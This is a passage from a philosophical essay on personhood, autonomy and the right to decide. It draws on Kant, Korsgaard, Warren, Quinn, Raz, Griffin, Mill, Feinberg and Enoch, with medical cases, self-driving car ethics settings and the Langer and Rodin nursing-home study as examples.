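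A person can give up most of these identities, but she will always need some identity, because without one she would have no reasons to do anything. Korsgaard argues that when a nurse treats being a nurse as a source of reasons, she therefore also values herself as the kind of being who needs reasons. This is her humanity, or moral identity. It makes her a member of what Kant called the kingdom of ends, the community of all rational beings, and gives her duties to all of them. On this view, autonomy is the source of every obligation, moral or not, since the capacity that gives the nurse the moral law also gives her reasons to turn up for the night shift.

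If the argument succeeds, it closes much of the gap between moral and personal autonomy. Many critics doubt the step from "I must value my own humanity" to "I must value yours." Korsgaard replies that reasons are essentially public, so I cannot treat my own as reasons while giving yours no weight.

Even if we grant this, the argument does not give anyone normative authority in Mackenzie's sense. The nurse's identity gives her reasons, but her parents, who want her to take over the family shop, may value her humanity highly and sincerely think she would flourish there. To show that they must leave the decision to her, we would need the further premise that valuing someone as a source of reasons means letting her decide about her own life. The case of Ms H makes the difficulty worse. She too is acting on a practical identity, that of a traditional wife, and by the standards of that identity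 she is now worthless. Korsgaard could say that this identity conflicts with Ms H's humanity and so gives her no good reason to refuse treatment, but then Ms H's humanity counts against her decision.

### The two works behind the premise

Soltanzadeh and colleagues cite neither Kant nor Korsgaard for premise 2. They cite a book about moral status and an article about intensive care.

In *Moral Status* (1997), the philosopher Mary Anne Warren argues that no single property is the sole criterion of moral status, and proposes seven principles instead. Being alive gives an organism a little protection, and being able to suffer gives it more. Moral agents have full and equal basic rights, including rights to life and liberty. Human beings who are sentient but not moral agents have the same rights, within the limits of their capacities. The other three principles concern a thing's importance to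 an ecosystem, an animal's membership of a community with human beings, and the respect we owe to what other people consider valuable.

Warren treats moral agency as sufficient but not necessary for full moral status. Mary Warnock, reviewing Warren's book for Times Higher Education, took Warren to hold that no single factor is sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with Warren's principle about moral agents. On either reading, Warren does not make autonomy the criterion for full moral status.

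Moral agency, the ability to act on moral considerations and to answer for failing to, also differs from personal autonomy. For example, Hill's Deferential Wife, who lets her husband make all her decisions, can keep promises and deserve blame for breaking them. Warren's earlier paper on abortion comes closer to defining a person. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, it gives six central characteristics of persons: sentience, emotionality, reason, the capacity to communicate, self-awareness and moral agency. None is strictly necessary, but the more of them a being has, the more confident we can be in calling it a person.

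The other reference fits the premise even less well. Walker and Lovat (2015), in *Concepts of personhood and autonomy as they apply to end-of-life decisions*, argue that personhood is founded on relationships with others, not merely on rationality, and that autonomy also involves relationships. In their view, a patient in intensive care who becomes too ill to take part in decisions keeps both her personhood and her autonomy. Respect for her autonomy passes to the people she has relationships with, who should talk with the doctors, without coercion, about what would be best for her.

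This connects autonomy with personhood only by using "autonomy" for something a patient can keep when she can no longer decide anything, whereas Premise 1 defines it as the authority to *make* decisions. If a patient's autonomy can survive in her relatives' conversations, it isn't obvious that a rider loses any when a manufacturer fixes the settings of his car.

There are also practical reasons to hesitate. In a 2016 conference paper, *The Concepts of Personhood and Autonomy as they apply to end-of-life decisions*, Szabat argues that in decisions about deep sedation for the dying, the patient's own preferences should come first, even when those closest to her disagree. Ms H's case shows what could go wrong if those closest to a patient could overrule her, since until recently the person closest to her was a husband who was ashamed of her. Walker and Lovat's requirement that the dialogue be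 non-coercive and seek the patient's good would help keep his contempt out of it. But where a patient has made her wishes clear in advance, as Ms B did in her living will, Szabat's rule seems better.

Premise 2 could have had better support. Besides Kant, the philosopher Warren Quinn held that the capacity to will, his term for autonomy, is sufficient for rights to respect. *Conceptualising personhood in nursing care for people with altered consciousness* (Kivunja, 2024) describes accounts on which a person is a biological being with unique attributes and personal or relational autonomy. But other philosophers have proposed different criteria for personhood, including self-awareness, having plans for the future, and being able to care about something. So only some philosophers define personhood partly or wholly through autonomy, and whether they are right depends on how their definitions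 handle people who have little or no autonomy.

### People who cannot govern themselves

A patient under general anaesthetic cannot choose, reflect or object, but she is still a person, and it would still be wrong for the surgeon to take her kidney without her consent. So being a person can't require exercising autonomy. It might still require the capacity for autonomy, which she keeps while unconscious, just as a pianist keeps the ability to play while asleep.

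A newborn baby has the potential to acquire the capacity to govern his life, but he doesn't yet have that capacity, even in a dormant form. He is like a child who could learn the piano but has never had a lesson. Some philosophers conclude that he isn't a person. In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley argues that a being must have a kind of self-awareness to have a serious right to life, and newborns don't have it. Killing babies would devastate their parents and brutalise the killers, but those reasons against it are for the sake of other people and don't give the baby any claims of his own.

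Others say that the potential to become autonomous is enough for full moral status. Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the armed forces. The analogy is imperfect, because we do treat people differently for their potential. We offer music scholarships to promising children, and children would have a complaint if we failed to prepare them to vote one day. But if potential is enough, early fetuses usually have full moral status too, which many people who want to include babies will not accept. Potential also does not help people whose cognitive disabilities are severe and permanent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, some theories include them by "courtesy" or by "proxy", that is, on secondary grounds, but courtesy seems a rather weak protection against being used in a medical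 experiment.

Dementia is harder to classify because the capacity fades gradually. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in a 1999 article on Alzheimer's disease that many patients keep the *capacity to value* after they can no longer plan their lives or remember much of their past. A person who values something thinks it is good and worth defending, whereas she may badly want a biscuit without thinking that biscuits matter. Imagine a retired teacher with dementia who insists on helping another resident read the menu, and is upset if the staff brush her aside. She may not know which town she is in, and she may need someone to find her the menu, but she still has convictions about what is worth doing. Jaworska considers having such convictions central to autonomy, and thinks other people can help patients act on them.

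This greatly widens the range of people who count as autonomous, and it gives good reason to be suspicious of carers who stop giving patients a say once they are diagnosed. It does not cover the last stages of the disease, when a patient may no longer value anything. Jaworska later suggested that the capacity to care about something, as opposed to merely desiring it, is sufficient for full moral status but perhaps not necessary. Small children who care about a parent or a sister would qualify on this basis, but newborns would not. Allowing other grounds for full moral status is sensible, but it means giving up the claim that autonomy is necessary for it.

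### Thresholds

The capacities in these examples come in degrees, which raises a problem even for people who clearly have them. If autonomy makes us persons, then more autonomous people would seem to be more fully persons. The usual reply is that personhood requires only a minimum, and everyone who meets it has the same status. John Rawls compared this to a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as a point at the centre. On this view, someone who can value only one thing, and does so rarely, has the same status as someone with many different values.

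Richard Arneson finds this hard to accept. He asks why, if the ability to set ends is so important, it should make no difference that one person sets a great many and another can manage only a few simple choices. But if status rose with ability, cleverer people might have a stronger right not to be killed, and few are willing to believe that. Ian Carter offers a reason to ignore differences in ability above the threshold. He thinks that once we know people meet the minimum, treating them with dignity involves refusing to grade their abilities.

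Warren defended equal status partly on practical grounds. She wrote that few of us could hope to live well without the rights that come with full status. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, objects that this contradicts her own account, on which a being with moral status matters in its own right and not just because recognising it benefits us. He adds that a racist could use the same reasoning to reserve full status for white people, because this would help them flourish. Warren could answer that practical considerations may not override what follows from people's intrinsic properties, and adults of all races are moral agents. That would block the racist's argument, but it means that equal status rests mainly on moral agency and not on the practical benefit.

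Another problem is explaining why a being would need a particular degree of autonomy to count as a person, and not slightly less. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* distinguishes this from Arneson's complaint, which is about differences above the threshold. Many philosophers reply that the threshold is vague, like the line between short and tall, and that this is harmless because most cases are clear. The paper argues that a vague zone has edges too, and that vagueness is less tolerable when so much depends on which side a being falls.

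The paper proposes accepting that any threshold is arbitrary and letting status change only moderately there. Large differences in status must then come mainly from how far beings are from the threshold. The paper therefore concludes that we can't consistently hold both that all persons are equals and that they rank far above other animals. Someone convinced of human equality might reasonably see that as a reason to reconsider the proposal. Still, the paper shows that the threshold needs more defence than it usually gets.

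If the threshold view is right, differences in autonomy above the minimum do not make anyone more or less of a person, which protects equality. A rider who can adjust fifteen settings is no more a person than one who can adjust none, so the value of having more choices must come from something other than personhood. Full moral status also does not guarantee authority over one's own decisions. As the entry on moral status notes, a seven-year-old normally has full status, yet her parents may still treat her paternalistically in some respects. They may take her to the dentist, for example, though they may not experiment on her.

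### Persons through other people

Relational accounts of personhood start with people who are hard to include in capacity accounts. Lenart (2014) argues that the usual concept of a person excludes newborns, people with dementia or severe cognitive disabilities, and patients in vegetative states. Lenart instead grounds personhood in relations of care. On this view, a baby is a person partly because others hold him, feed him and have a place for him in their lives.

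This adds something that a list of mental abilities leaves out, but it seems to exclude the people who most need protection. Ms H's husband stopped caring about her, and that can't have made her less of a person. Warren (1989) thought social relationships were part of the foundation of moral rights, but she described rights as a moral floor, a minimum of protection that remains when caring relationships break down or never existed.

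Several African philosophers have worked out relational accounts in more detail. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti contrasted Western definitions of a person, which pick out some feature of the isolated individual, with an African view on which the community makes someone a person. In his account, people become persons gradually, by taking on obligations and growing into the life of the community, and they can fail at it. This is closer to moral maturity than to the status that protects a baby from being killed, so his view doesn't directly compete with Kant's. But it does reverse the order of explanation in premise 2, since an individual becomes a person by taking part in a shared life rather than by governing a separate one. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti gave the community too large a role, because people also have their own capacity to choose, which they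 can use to question the community's values.

Thaddeus Metz's theory is about moral status in the usual sense. He bases this status on the capacity for communal relationships, in which people identify with each other and care about each other's good. Someone who can both take part in such relationships and be the object of them has full status. A being that others can include and care for, but that cannot reciprocate, has a lesser status. Because status depends on the *capacity* to relate, a hermit or an abandoned wife does not lose any. But relying on a capacity also raises familiar questions about degrees and thresholds, and some severely disabled people may fall short of full status.

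These ideas have begun to affect principles for technology. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) draw on Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of interdependence, to propose principles for trust in AI. They follow the philosopher Kevin Behrens in replacing "respect for autonomy" with "respect for persons", which is meant to cover communal relations as well as individual choices. They say every person's dignity deserves respect, even if others think her rational capacity is reduced. But they also adopt Metz's distinction between people with and without agency, and accept that our responsibilities to the two groups differ. These commitments are compatible if the groups are owed different kinds of treatment, such as asking one patient for consent and protecting another who can't give it, but they are harder to reconcile if one group matters less.

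In *The End of Personhood* (2024), Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby argues that the concept of personhood is at best unhelpful to much of bioethics and at worst harmful. She thinks bioethicists should ask directly how we ought to treat a given being and why, and answer in terms of its interests, its sentience and the respect it is owed. Matthews (2024), in *Personhood, Dementia, and Bioethics*, replies that if bioethicists stop theorising about personhood, others may take up the concept elsewhere. This dispute could matter a great deal for a patient with advanced dementia. It matters much less for Doug Fulop in his stopped Waymo, because almost any of these theories of personhood would count him as a person, including those that make no use of autonomy. He would need an argument that persons are entitled to make decisions of that kind.

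## The right to decide and the decisions it covers

Philosophers have mainly offered two explanations of why people are entitled to make certain decisions themselves. On a *status* theory, leaving these decisions to them is the right way to treat beings like them, whether or not it makes their lives better. On an *interest* theory, people have the right because deciding is good for them, or leads to things that are. The argument for ethics settings draws on both theories, since it relies on the value of autonomy and on a duty to respect it. Combining them often causes no problem because they support the same conclusions in most cases, but they can differ on how strong the right is and which decisions it covers.

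### Belonging to oneself

Warren Quinn's status theory starts from the idea that a person's body and mind are parts of him, not things he owns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights quotes his conclusion that it is fitting for him to have "primary say over what may be done to them", and that denying him this would be "a grave indignity". Quinn rejected the explanation that people should have this say because it makes everyone better off. He thought respecting rights is good because people have them, not the other way round.

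Quinn held that something is morally mine only if my say over it can stand even when other people need it more. In a society where doctors may take anyone's spare kidney whenever doing so saves a life, a healthy man might live to ninety with both kidneys because nobody ever needed one. They still would not have been his in Quinn's sense, because he could keep them only until someone with a better claim asked for one.

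Frances Kamm similarly suggests that letting people speak may be the only appropriate way to treat beings with minds of their own. In *Personal Rights and Public Space*, Nagel (1995) holds that rights give every member of the moral community an inviolable status, which others may not sacrifice for a greater total good. He thinks this status protects even bigoted speech, because the state has no authority to judge what people may express.

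These theories fit the case of Ms B, the paralysed patient who asked her hospital to switch off her ventilator. A status theorist can say that the hospital wronged her by leaving it on, whether or not she would eventually have enjoyed her life.

It is harder to say why it is fitting for people to have such rights. Jeremy Bentham called the doctrine of natural rights "flat assertion", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Nagel's admission that it has been extremely difficult to make the underlying value intelligible. Zylberman, in *Dignity and Rights*, argues that dignity and rights are equally fundamental and depend on each other, so we should stop trying to derive either from the other. That may be correct, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that Fulop has the right.

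Quinn's reason also covers only some decisions. A man has the say over his kidneys because they are part of him, but that reason doesn't extend to his taxi. Quinn adds that a person has "ends of his own", which might extend the right to his career or his marriage. But people pursue most of their ends using things and places that others also have claims on.

Status theories also have trouble explaining why rights cover some decisions and not others. A competent patient may refuse any operation but may not demand whichever one she likes, and many countries let an adult give away a kidney but not sell it. The fact that the kidney is part of her body doesn't obviously explain both rules on its own.

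### Interests and options

According to Joseph Raz, someone has a right when some aspect of her well-being is reason enough to put others under a duty. For example, a child has a right to education because her interest in it is enough to oblige others to educate her, whether or not the economy benefits.

Raz thinks autonomy is part of what makes a life go well, at least in modern societies. An autonomous person partly shapes her life through successive decisions. To do this, she needs certain mental abilities, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz illustrates the need for options with two people who are not autonomous because they lack such a range. A man stuck in a pit can decide when to sleep and when to move about, but nothing important. A woman shares a desert island with a carnivorous animal that is hunting her, and all her decisions, though momentous,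 are about staying alive.

If autonomy requires options, someone may have to provide them, since leaving people alone will not always be enough. Partly for this reason, Raz denies that there is a general right to personal autonomy. He argues that one person's interest cannot oblige a whole society to maintain the professions, institutions and customs she might want to choose among. He still thinks that governments should promote autonomy and that people have narrower rights that help protect it.

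Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. If a man chooses cruelty for himself, the fact that he chose it does not make his life better. So a follower of Raz could not accept that adjustable ethics settings are valuable no matter how users adjust them.

An interest theorist can also defend Ms B's refusal, but the defence depends on more facts about her. A similar patient might come to find her life worth living within two years if she were kept alive. To defend that patient's refusal, the interest theorist has to say either that her interest in deciding outweighs everything she would gain, or that living on against her will would spoil those gains. One of these claims may well have been true of Ms B, but both may be false of some other patients who refuse a ventilator.

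The opposite complaint is that interest theories are too flexible. People have many interests, and predictions about what will serve them are imprecise, so a theorist can start with the rights she wants and then find interests to match.

### Griffin on normative agency

James Griffin tried to combine the appeal to personhood with an account of what rights are good for. In *On Human Rights* (2008), he argued that rights protect *normative agency*, our capacity to form an idea of a worthwhile life and pursue it. He thought people often value this capacity more than happiness.

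Griffin derived three very general rights from normative agency. The first is a right to autonomy, which he used in a narrower sense than usual to mean choosing one's own path without anyone else controlling the choice. The second is a right to liberty, which means that others must not forcibly stop a person from following the path she has chosen. The third is a right to minimum provision, meaning the education, information and material resources she needs to choose a path or follow it. A woman who spends every waking hour looking for food has little chance to act on an idea of a good life, even if nobody interferes with her.

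Unlike Quinn, Griffin did not think personhood alone could settle what others may do to someone's body. Someone who loses a kidney can still be a normative agent after recovering from the operation. He explained why the state still may not take a kidney by appealing to what he called practicalities, facts about human nature and society that help determine where a right begins and ends. For instance, we might want a wide safety margin around people's bodies because officials could not be trusted with a narrow one.

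Raz objected that Griffin had to choose how much agency human rights protect. If they protect only the basic capacity, they protect too little, because even a slave can usually form an idea of a good life. If they protect whatever people need to exercise the capacity successfully, it is hard to see how they stop short of guaranteeing everyone a good life. Griffin answered that human rights protect both having the capacity and being able to exercise it, but not flourishing. A slave can't exercise it because someone else decides how he spends his days. A bored accountant can, even if he isn't flourishing. This answer settles clear cases, but in cases like the kidney, what the right covers depends heavily on practicalities, and a critic could fairly say that the right is then based as much on social policy as on personhood.

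John Tasioulas objected to resting human rights on agency alone. Torture stops its victims from deciding for themselves, but he thinks their agony is also part of why they have a right against it. Griffin replied that torturers typically aim to break someone's will and make them confess or betray a friend. He also pointed out that people can cause each other great pain, as in a bitter marriage, without violating any human right. If every important interest could ground a human right, the phrase "human right" would mean little more than "something important". Tasioulas thinks a threshold solves this problem, since an interest grounds a right only when it is serious enough to justify imposing duties on others.

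Tasioulas seems to be right about torture. Someone who tortured a prisoner for fun, without trying to make him do anything, would surely violate the same right not to be tortured. If so, autonomy is one of several interests that ground rights, and an interest in staying alive or avoiding pain can compete with it.

### One refusal and five other patients

Suppose an infection is about to leave five hospital patients permanently unable to govern their own lives. A sixth patient, Lena, is there with a broken wrist, and her bone marrow would cure all five. Taking it would hurt for a few days but do no lasting damage. She understands this and refuses. May the doctors sedate her and take it anyway?

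If autonomy is a good and we should bring about as much of it as possible, they may override Lena. Doing so blocks one decision, after which she will go on running her life as before, while the five stand to lose every decision they would ever have made.

If Lena's autonomy is a constraint, it limits what others may do to her for the sake of any goal, even that of increasing autonomy. Robert Nozick called such rights *side constraints*. *The Value of Inviolability* describes them as having a claim to priority for everyone, even where balancing them against the general good would not support that priority. On this view, the doctors must leave Lena's marrow alone and look for another donor.

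On Raz's theory, Lena's interest in controlling her body is enough to put the doctors under a duty, but the theory leaves open what happens when this duty conflicts with the needs of five others. Griffin thought that rights should resist trade-offs without being immune to them. Since donating marrow would hardly affect Lena's agency, he would probably need to appeal to the practicalities again to protect her, such as the risk that people would stop going to hospital with broken wrists.

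A second version of the case is harder for defenders of constraints. Suppose the threat comes from another hospital instead of the infection. It will forcibly take marrow from five patients unless Lena's doctors forcibly take hers. Both options now involve the same kind of violation. If forcing people is so objectionable, why not prefer that it happen once rather than five times? Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology.

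Nagel and Kamm answer by distinguishing what happens to people from their moral status. If the doctors may force Lena, then others may force anyone, including the five, when that would protect more people. If they may not, all six are inviolable, even though the other hospital wrongs five of them. *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (2015) defends this answer. Bruns (2021) develops it into a theory of "hyperinviolability", on which our moral standing matters more than what might happen to us. A Mises Institute column quotes Nagel as saying he would accept a significantly higher chance of being murdered to keep his right not to be murdered.

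Some people would choose the lower risk instead, and they don't seem confused. The five patients could also claim another kind of status, that of someone whom others must rescue even if this harms a bystander. Making it harder to use Lena also makes it harder to rescue them. And even if a world of inviolable people would be better, this wouldn't show that people are inviolable. Quinn's thought that the marrow is simply hers is a better reason to leave her alone, though it comes close to restating the right. Many people will be surer that the doctors must not sedate Lena than of any explanation why.

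Most defenders of constraints also allow exceptions. Nagel concedes that some evils are great enough to justify murdering or torturing an innocent person. If Lena's marrow could save five million people, he might let the doctors take it. He would then have to explain why the consequences can justify taking it to save five million people but not to save five.

Whether autonomy is a constraint on others or a good to be promoted also affects decisions about one's own life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that nobody can consistently appeal to autonomy to defend voluntary euthanasia, because death destroys autonomy. That argument works only if autonomy is something we should preserve. If it is an authority that others must respect, a person can use it to end her own life. The encyclopedia adds that the argument may rule out too much, because it would count against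 respecting any decision that leaves a person with less choice later.

### Mill's sphere and Feinberg's territory

If people have a right this strong, it can't cover everything that affects them, because their decisions would constantly conflict. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good. People are therefore free in their *self-regarding* conduct, which directly and chiefly affects themselves. Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but not anyone simply for being drunk.

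Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, adds the example of a bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening and gets up fresh for work. His drinking saddens the colleagues who like him and sets a bad example to anyone who hears about it. He could also be improving his talents or spending his money on other things. Feinberg thinks that even together, these facts give nobody a right to stop him. He compares stopping him to one country invading another for failing to stimulate the world economy, which he says would be preposterous.

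Mill's main arguments for protecting this sphere concern people's own good. Adults usually know their own interests better than officials do, and they develop their judgment only by using it. These arguments support a very strong presumption against interfering, but not an absolute ban. Mill himself thought the law should not recognise a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery.

Feinberg wants something firmer. He considers four ways in which a person's right to decide might be related to her own good:

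- She has the right only because, and only as far as, it promotes her good.
- The right and her good always coincide, because interference always costs her more than it saves. Feinberg thinks this attracted Mill, who could not show that it holds in every case.
- The right does not derive from her good, and it takes precedence when the two conflict.
- The right and her good are separate values, and we must balance them case by case.

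Feinberg prefers the view that the right takes precedence, which he calls *personal sovereignty*. He models it on the sovereignty of nations. A foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes its sovereignty, as fighter jets over its capital would, though less seriously. A government that respects its neighbour's sovereignty will not excuse the boat on the grounds that the intrusion was small and the fish were needed. Likewise, nobody may weigh a person's sovereignty over her own domain against her health, her wealth or even her future freedom. If an adult wants an operation that will make her infertile, and a surgeon is willing to perform it, the state may not forbid it as imprudent.

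He admits that he can't demonstrate any of this, and asks readers to imagine being the person whom others overrule. You would be glad to have someone correct your mistake about a fact, but you would not want others to impose their values on you when you disagreed about which risks were worth taking. This is persuasive about a mountaineer, but less so about a man who knows that seat belts save lives, very much wants to live, and just doesn't bother to wear his. A law that makes him buckle up does not impose anyone else's values on him.

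Seat-belt laws are another difficulty for Feinberg because he holds that sovereignty is all or nothing, so he can't call such a law a minor invasion that its benefits outweigh. He recommends that liberals who would rather not fight over seat belts redraw the boundary to give absolute protection only to "critical life-decisions", such as what to study, which career to enter, whom to marry, which church to join and whether to have children.

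### Ventilators, seat belts, routes and music

The argument for ethics settings uses another test, practical importance, which a decision passes if it shapes how one's own life goes or who one is. Decisions can do this to different degrees, so the test fits an interest theory better than a sovereignty theory. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe Ali, a woman whose boss keeps giving her projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for others. They count interference with people's decisions as a limit on autonomy even when it is justified, so Ali's boss could limit her autonomy without violating her rights.

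The table applies the tests to four decisions by a competent adult.

| Decision | Mill: chiefly self-regarding? | Feinberg: within personal sovereignty? | Of practical importance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a ventilator | Yes | Yes, on either boundary | Yes |
| Riding alone without a seat belt | Mostly | Only if it covers all self-regarding choices | Disputed |
| Choosing a route home | Depends on the road | At most on the wider boundary | Rarely |
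| Choosing music for one's headphones | Yes | Only if it covers all self-regarding choices | Rarely |

All the tests protect Ms B's decision. Her death would grieve her family and distress some of the staff, but Mill would regard these effects as indirect. Feinberg's point about the willing surgeon does not count against her, because she was withdrawing her consent to a machine that was already acting on her body, not asking for an operation that a doctor might decline to perform.

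The seat belt divides them because "importance" is ambiguous. For most people, going without a belt expresses nothing about who they are, so a law that requires it, or a car that will not start until its driver buckles up, takes little from them. But the decision can leave someone unable to walk. If importance depends on the stakes, people have most authority over the choices that could hurt them most, which are the ones a paternalist most wants to control. If it depends on what the decision means to the person, Ms B's decision still clearly qualifies, but the careless driver's does not. Mackenzie's emphasis on practical identity favours this second reading.

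On Griffin's view, restricting people's choice of route with a one-way street would hardly threaten anyone's normative agency. But Feinberg lists where and how to move one's body through public space among the decisions that autonomy involves, though he adds that a person's private space shrinks almost to nothing in a busy street. A route can matter a great deal. A woman may go the long way round to avoid the street where her violent ex-husband lives, and an observer who saw only the two journey times would think her choice unimportant. If the test is what a decision means to the person making it, outsiders will often need to ask that person.

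Music is the clearest case against using practical importance to set the limits of the right to decide. Few people's lives would change if they had listened to a different song this morning, but a government that banned music on headphones would plainly be overstepping its authority. Mill's test explains why, since the listener is bothering nobody. Small choices also add up. Someone who could make every major decision in her life but had to accept another person's choice of songs, meals and walks every day would have good reason to feel that her life was not her own. Practical importance is a better measure of how serious a restriction is than of whether the person had the authority to decide.

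### Is any decision purely self-regarding?

Mill conceded that nobody is entirely isolated and that what people do to themselves can seriously affect those close to them. Feinberg agreed that decisions that affect only the person making them are hard to find, but he thought a rough distinction between these and other decisions was good enough, just as we can tell night from day despite twilight.

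Seat belts show how easily it can become unclear whether a choice is self-regarding. An unbelted passenger in the back can crush the person in front of him. Even a man who drives alone may leave children without a father, or need years of treatment at public expense. If the cost of treating him means that his choice is not self-regarding, the same is true of skiing and overeating, and very few choices would be self-regarding.

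Feinberg's list of critical life-decisions raises a different problem, because some of them are not self-regarding. A marriage changes two lives, and having a child creates a third party who did not consent. We think of these as people's own decisions despite their effects on others. So if people have authority over these decisions, it can't be because nobody else is affected.

A better explanation is that nobody else has a claim to a different decision. The nurse whose parents wanted her to take over the family shop may seriously harm them by refusing, since the shop may have to close, but she does not owe them her working life. Mill similarly argued that the winner of a competitive examination gains by other people's loss, yet the losers have no right to be protected from that kind of disappointment. A prospective husband does have a claim, because nobody may marry him without his consent.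 A woman's authority over her own marriage therefore covers only whether she will accept him.

This keeps Mill's boundary but makes it harder to apply. We can no longer tell whether a decision belongs to someone just by looking at whom it affects, because we first need to know what those people are entitled to. That is easy with headphones, harder with a driver who takes a short cut through a residential street, and harder still with a car's instructions about whom to protect in a crash. The driver may have an excellent reason to hurry, but the people who live on the street still have some claim to quiet and to a safe crossing.

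## Whether restricting a choice harms the person

If somebody else makes a decision that clearly belongs to one person, she has a complaint. People sometimes put it strongly, saying that the restriction harms her *as a person*, as though it damaged the thing in her that others ought to respect. The 2020 argument for ethics settings does not go that far, but anyone who bases the value of autonomy on personhood will be tempted to.

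"Autonomy" can refer to the capacity to govern oneself or to the exercise of that capacity. If having the capacity makes someone a person, blocking one of her choices leaves her personhood intact. If exercising it makes her a person, blocking a choice does take something away, but so does falling asleep. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint isn't governing herself either. If she stopped being a person at that moment, the robber would owe her less while pointing the gun at her than he did before he drew it, which can't be right.

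The second option might be revised to say that people are persons because they govern themselves over the course of their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy both distinguish *local* autonomy, which concerns a particular action or motive, from *global* autonomy, which concerns the person as a whole. An addicted smoker may lack autonomy about cigarettes and still be an autonomous person. The revised view counts the sleeper and the clerk as persons again, but it also makes one blocked choice only a local matter. And it has the terrible implication that someone enslaved from birth, who has hardly ever governed her own life, is not a person.

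Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, count using the capacity for autonomy as one part of full autonomy, so someone who has the capacity but never uses it is not fully autonomous. But they base the right to respect on capacities and potentials, because if only people who lead autonomous lives had that right, a girl whose family had prevented her from ever becoming autonomous would have no grounds to complain about what her family did.

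This seems the better choice, and it means accepting that an ordinary restriction doesn't damage personhood. If personhood requires only enough capacity, as threshold accounts hold, even a modest loss would not damage it. But "harming someone as a person" might mean something less literal, such as setting back an interest she has because she is a person, gradually wearing down her capacity, or treating her as though she had a lower status than she has.

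### The interest in running one's own life

A restriction could harm someone as a person by setting back her interest in running her own life. Similarly, breaking a violinist's finger harms her as a violinist, even though she remains one, by setting back an interest she has because she plays. Stealing her bicycle does not harm her as a violinist.

Many philosophers believe that people have an interest in living by their own values and choices. In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) assumes that a person's life is better, other things being equal, if her own values and choices shape it to a considerable extent. If so, a restriction can make her life worse in one respect even if she is just as happy as before.

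How much worse off a restriction leaves someone depends on what she loses. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's comparison between laws that hinder people's religious practice and traffic lights that make them stop. Traffic lights interfere with most drivers far more often, but they don't leave anyone less able to shape their own life. Laitinen and Sahlgren say that having to stop at a red light is not really a violation of autonomy. A defender of the interest view needn't go that far and can say only that the setback is tiny.

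Sometimes a restriction causes no overall setback. A man about to try a very addictive drug may end up running more of his own life if someone takes it away from him. Taking the drug away overrides his choice, but it may still help him if what matters is how far his values and choices shape his life as a whole. So the interest view is a reasonable account of what "harmed as a person" means, but we can't conclude from it that every restriction harms people in this way.

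### Enoch on sovereignty and non-alienation

People tend to choose what they value, but when they don't, it is unclear what their interest in autonomy consists of. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch separates two concerns. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over a decision. *Non-alienation* is a fit between a person's life and her deep commitments, so that what happens in it isn't alien to her.

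An addicted smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes still has the right to decide whether to smoke. If a hospital confiscates his cigarettes without asking, it violates that right, but it may also leave him living closer to his own values.

Enoch uses the distinction to explain why *hypothetical consent*, meaning what someone would have agreed to if asked, is puzzling. It often seems to matter, even though the person never actually agreed. Suppose a surgeon who is removing a woman's appendix finds a second problem that will kill her by morning. Knowing that she would want him to fix it gives him a good reason to go ahead. But if he found the problem on a scan the day before, he would have to ask her, even if he knew what she would say.

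Enoch's distinction makes sense of both reactions. If the surgeon knows what she would have agreed to, he can judge whether the operation fits her commitments, which can answer the worry about alienation. But this doesn't give her sovereignty, the final say over the decision. She can't have that while she is unconscious, so the best he can do for her is follow her values. Once she is awake, she can decide for herself, so he has to ask her.

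The hospital that kept Ms B on a ventilator violated both her sovereignty over the decision and her ability to live by her own convictions. Restrictions commonly violate only one of these. A parent who pressures a grown son into "freely" choosing a law degree he despises may leave him formally in charge of his life but unable to recognise it as his own. A manufacturer that fixes a self-driving car's ethics setting violates, at most, a rider's sovereignty if she would have chosen the same setting.

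This matters for the argument of Soltanzadeh and colleagues, because a company that knew enough about its riders could often guess what they would want. If non-alienation were all that mattered, guessing accurately would be as good as giving riders a menu of options. Only sovereignty gives a reason to let riders choose even when the company can accurately predict what they would want.

### What happens to people who lose control

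Someone who never gets to decide anything may lose the skill or confidence to decide, so restriction could eventually damage even the capacity for autonomy.

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin proposed that many old people in institutions such as nursing homes were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make, and that their condition might therefore be reversible.

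They tested this at a home in Hamden, Connecticut. They picked two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each. At a meeting on the fourth floor, the home's administrator emphasised the residents' responsibility for themselves. These residents got choices to make and a plant to look after. At a meeting on the second floor, the administrator emphasised the staff's responsibility for the residents. They got plants too, but the staff looked after the plants and made the decisions.

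According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, average happiness on the fourth floor rose from 6.31 a week before the meeting to 6.65 three weeks after it. On the second floor it fell from 5.99 to 5.84, and the difference between the two changes was significant at the 5% level. Langer and Rodin also reported that the fourth floor had become more alert and active.

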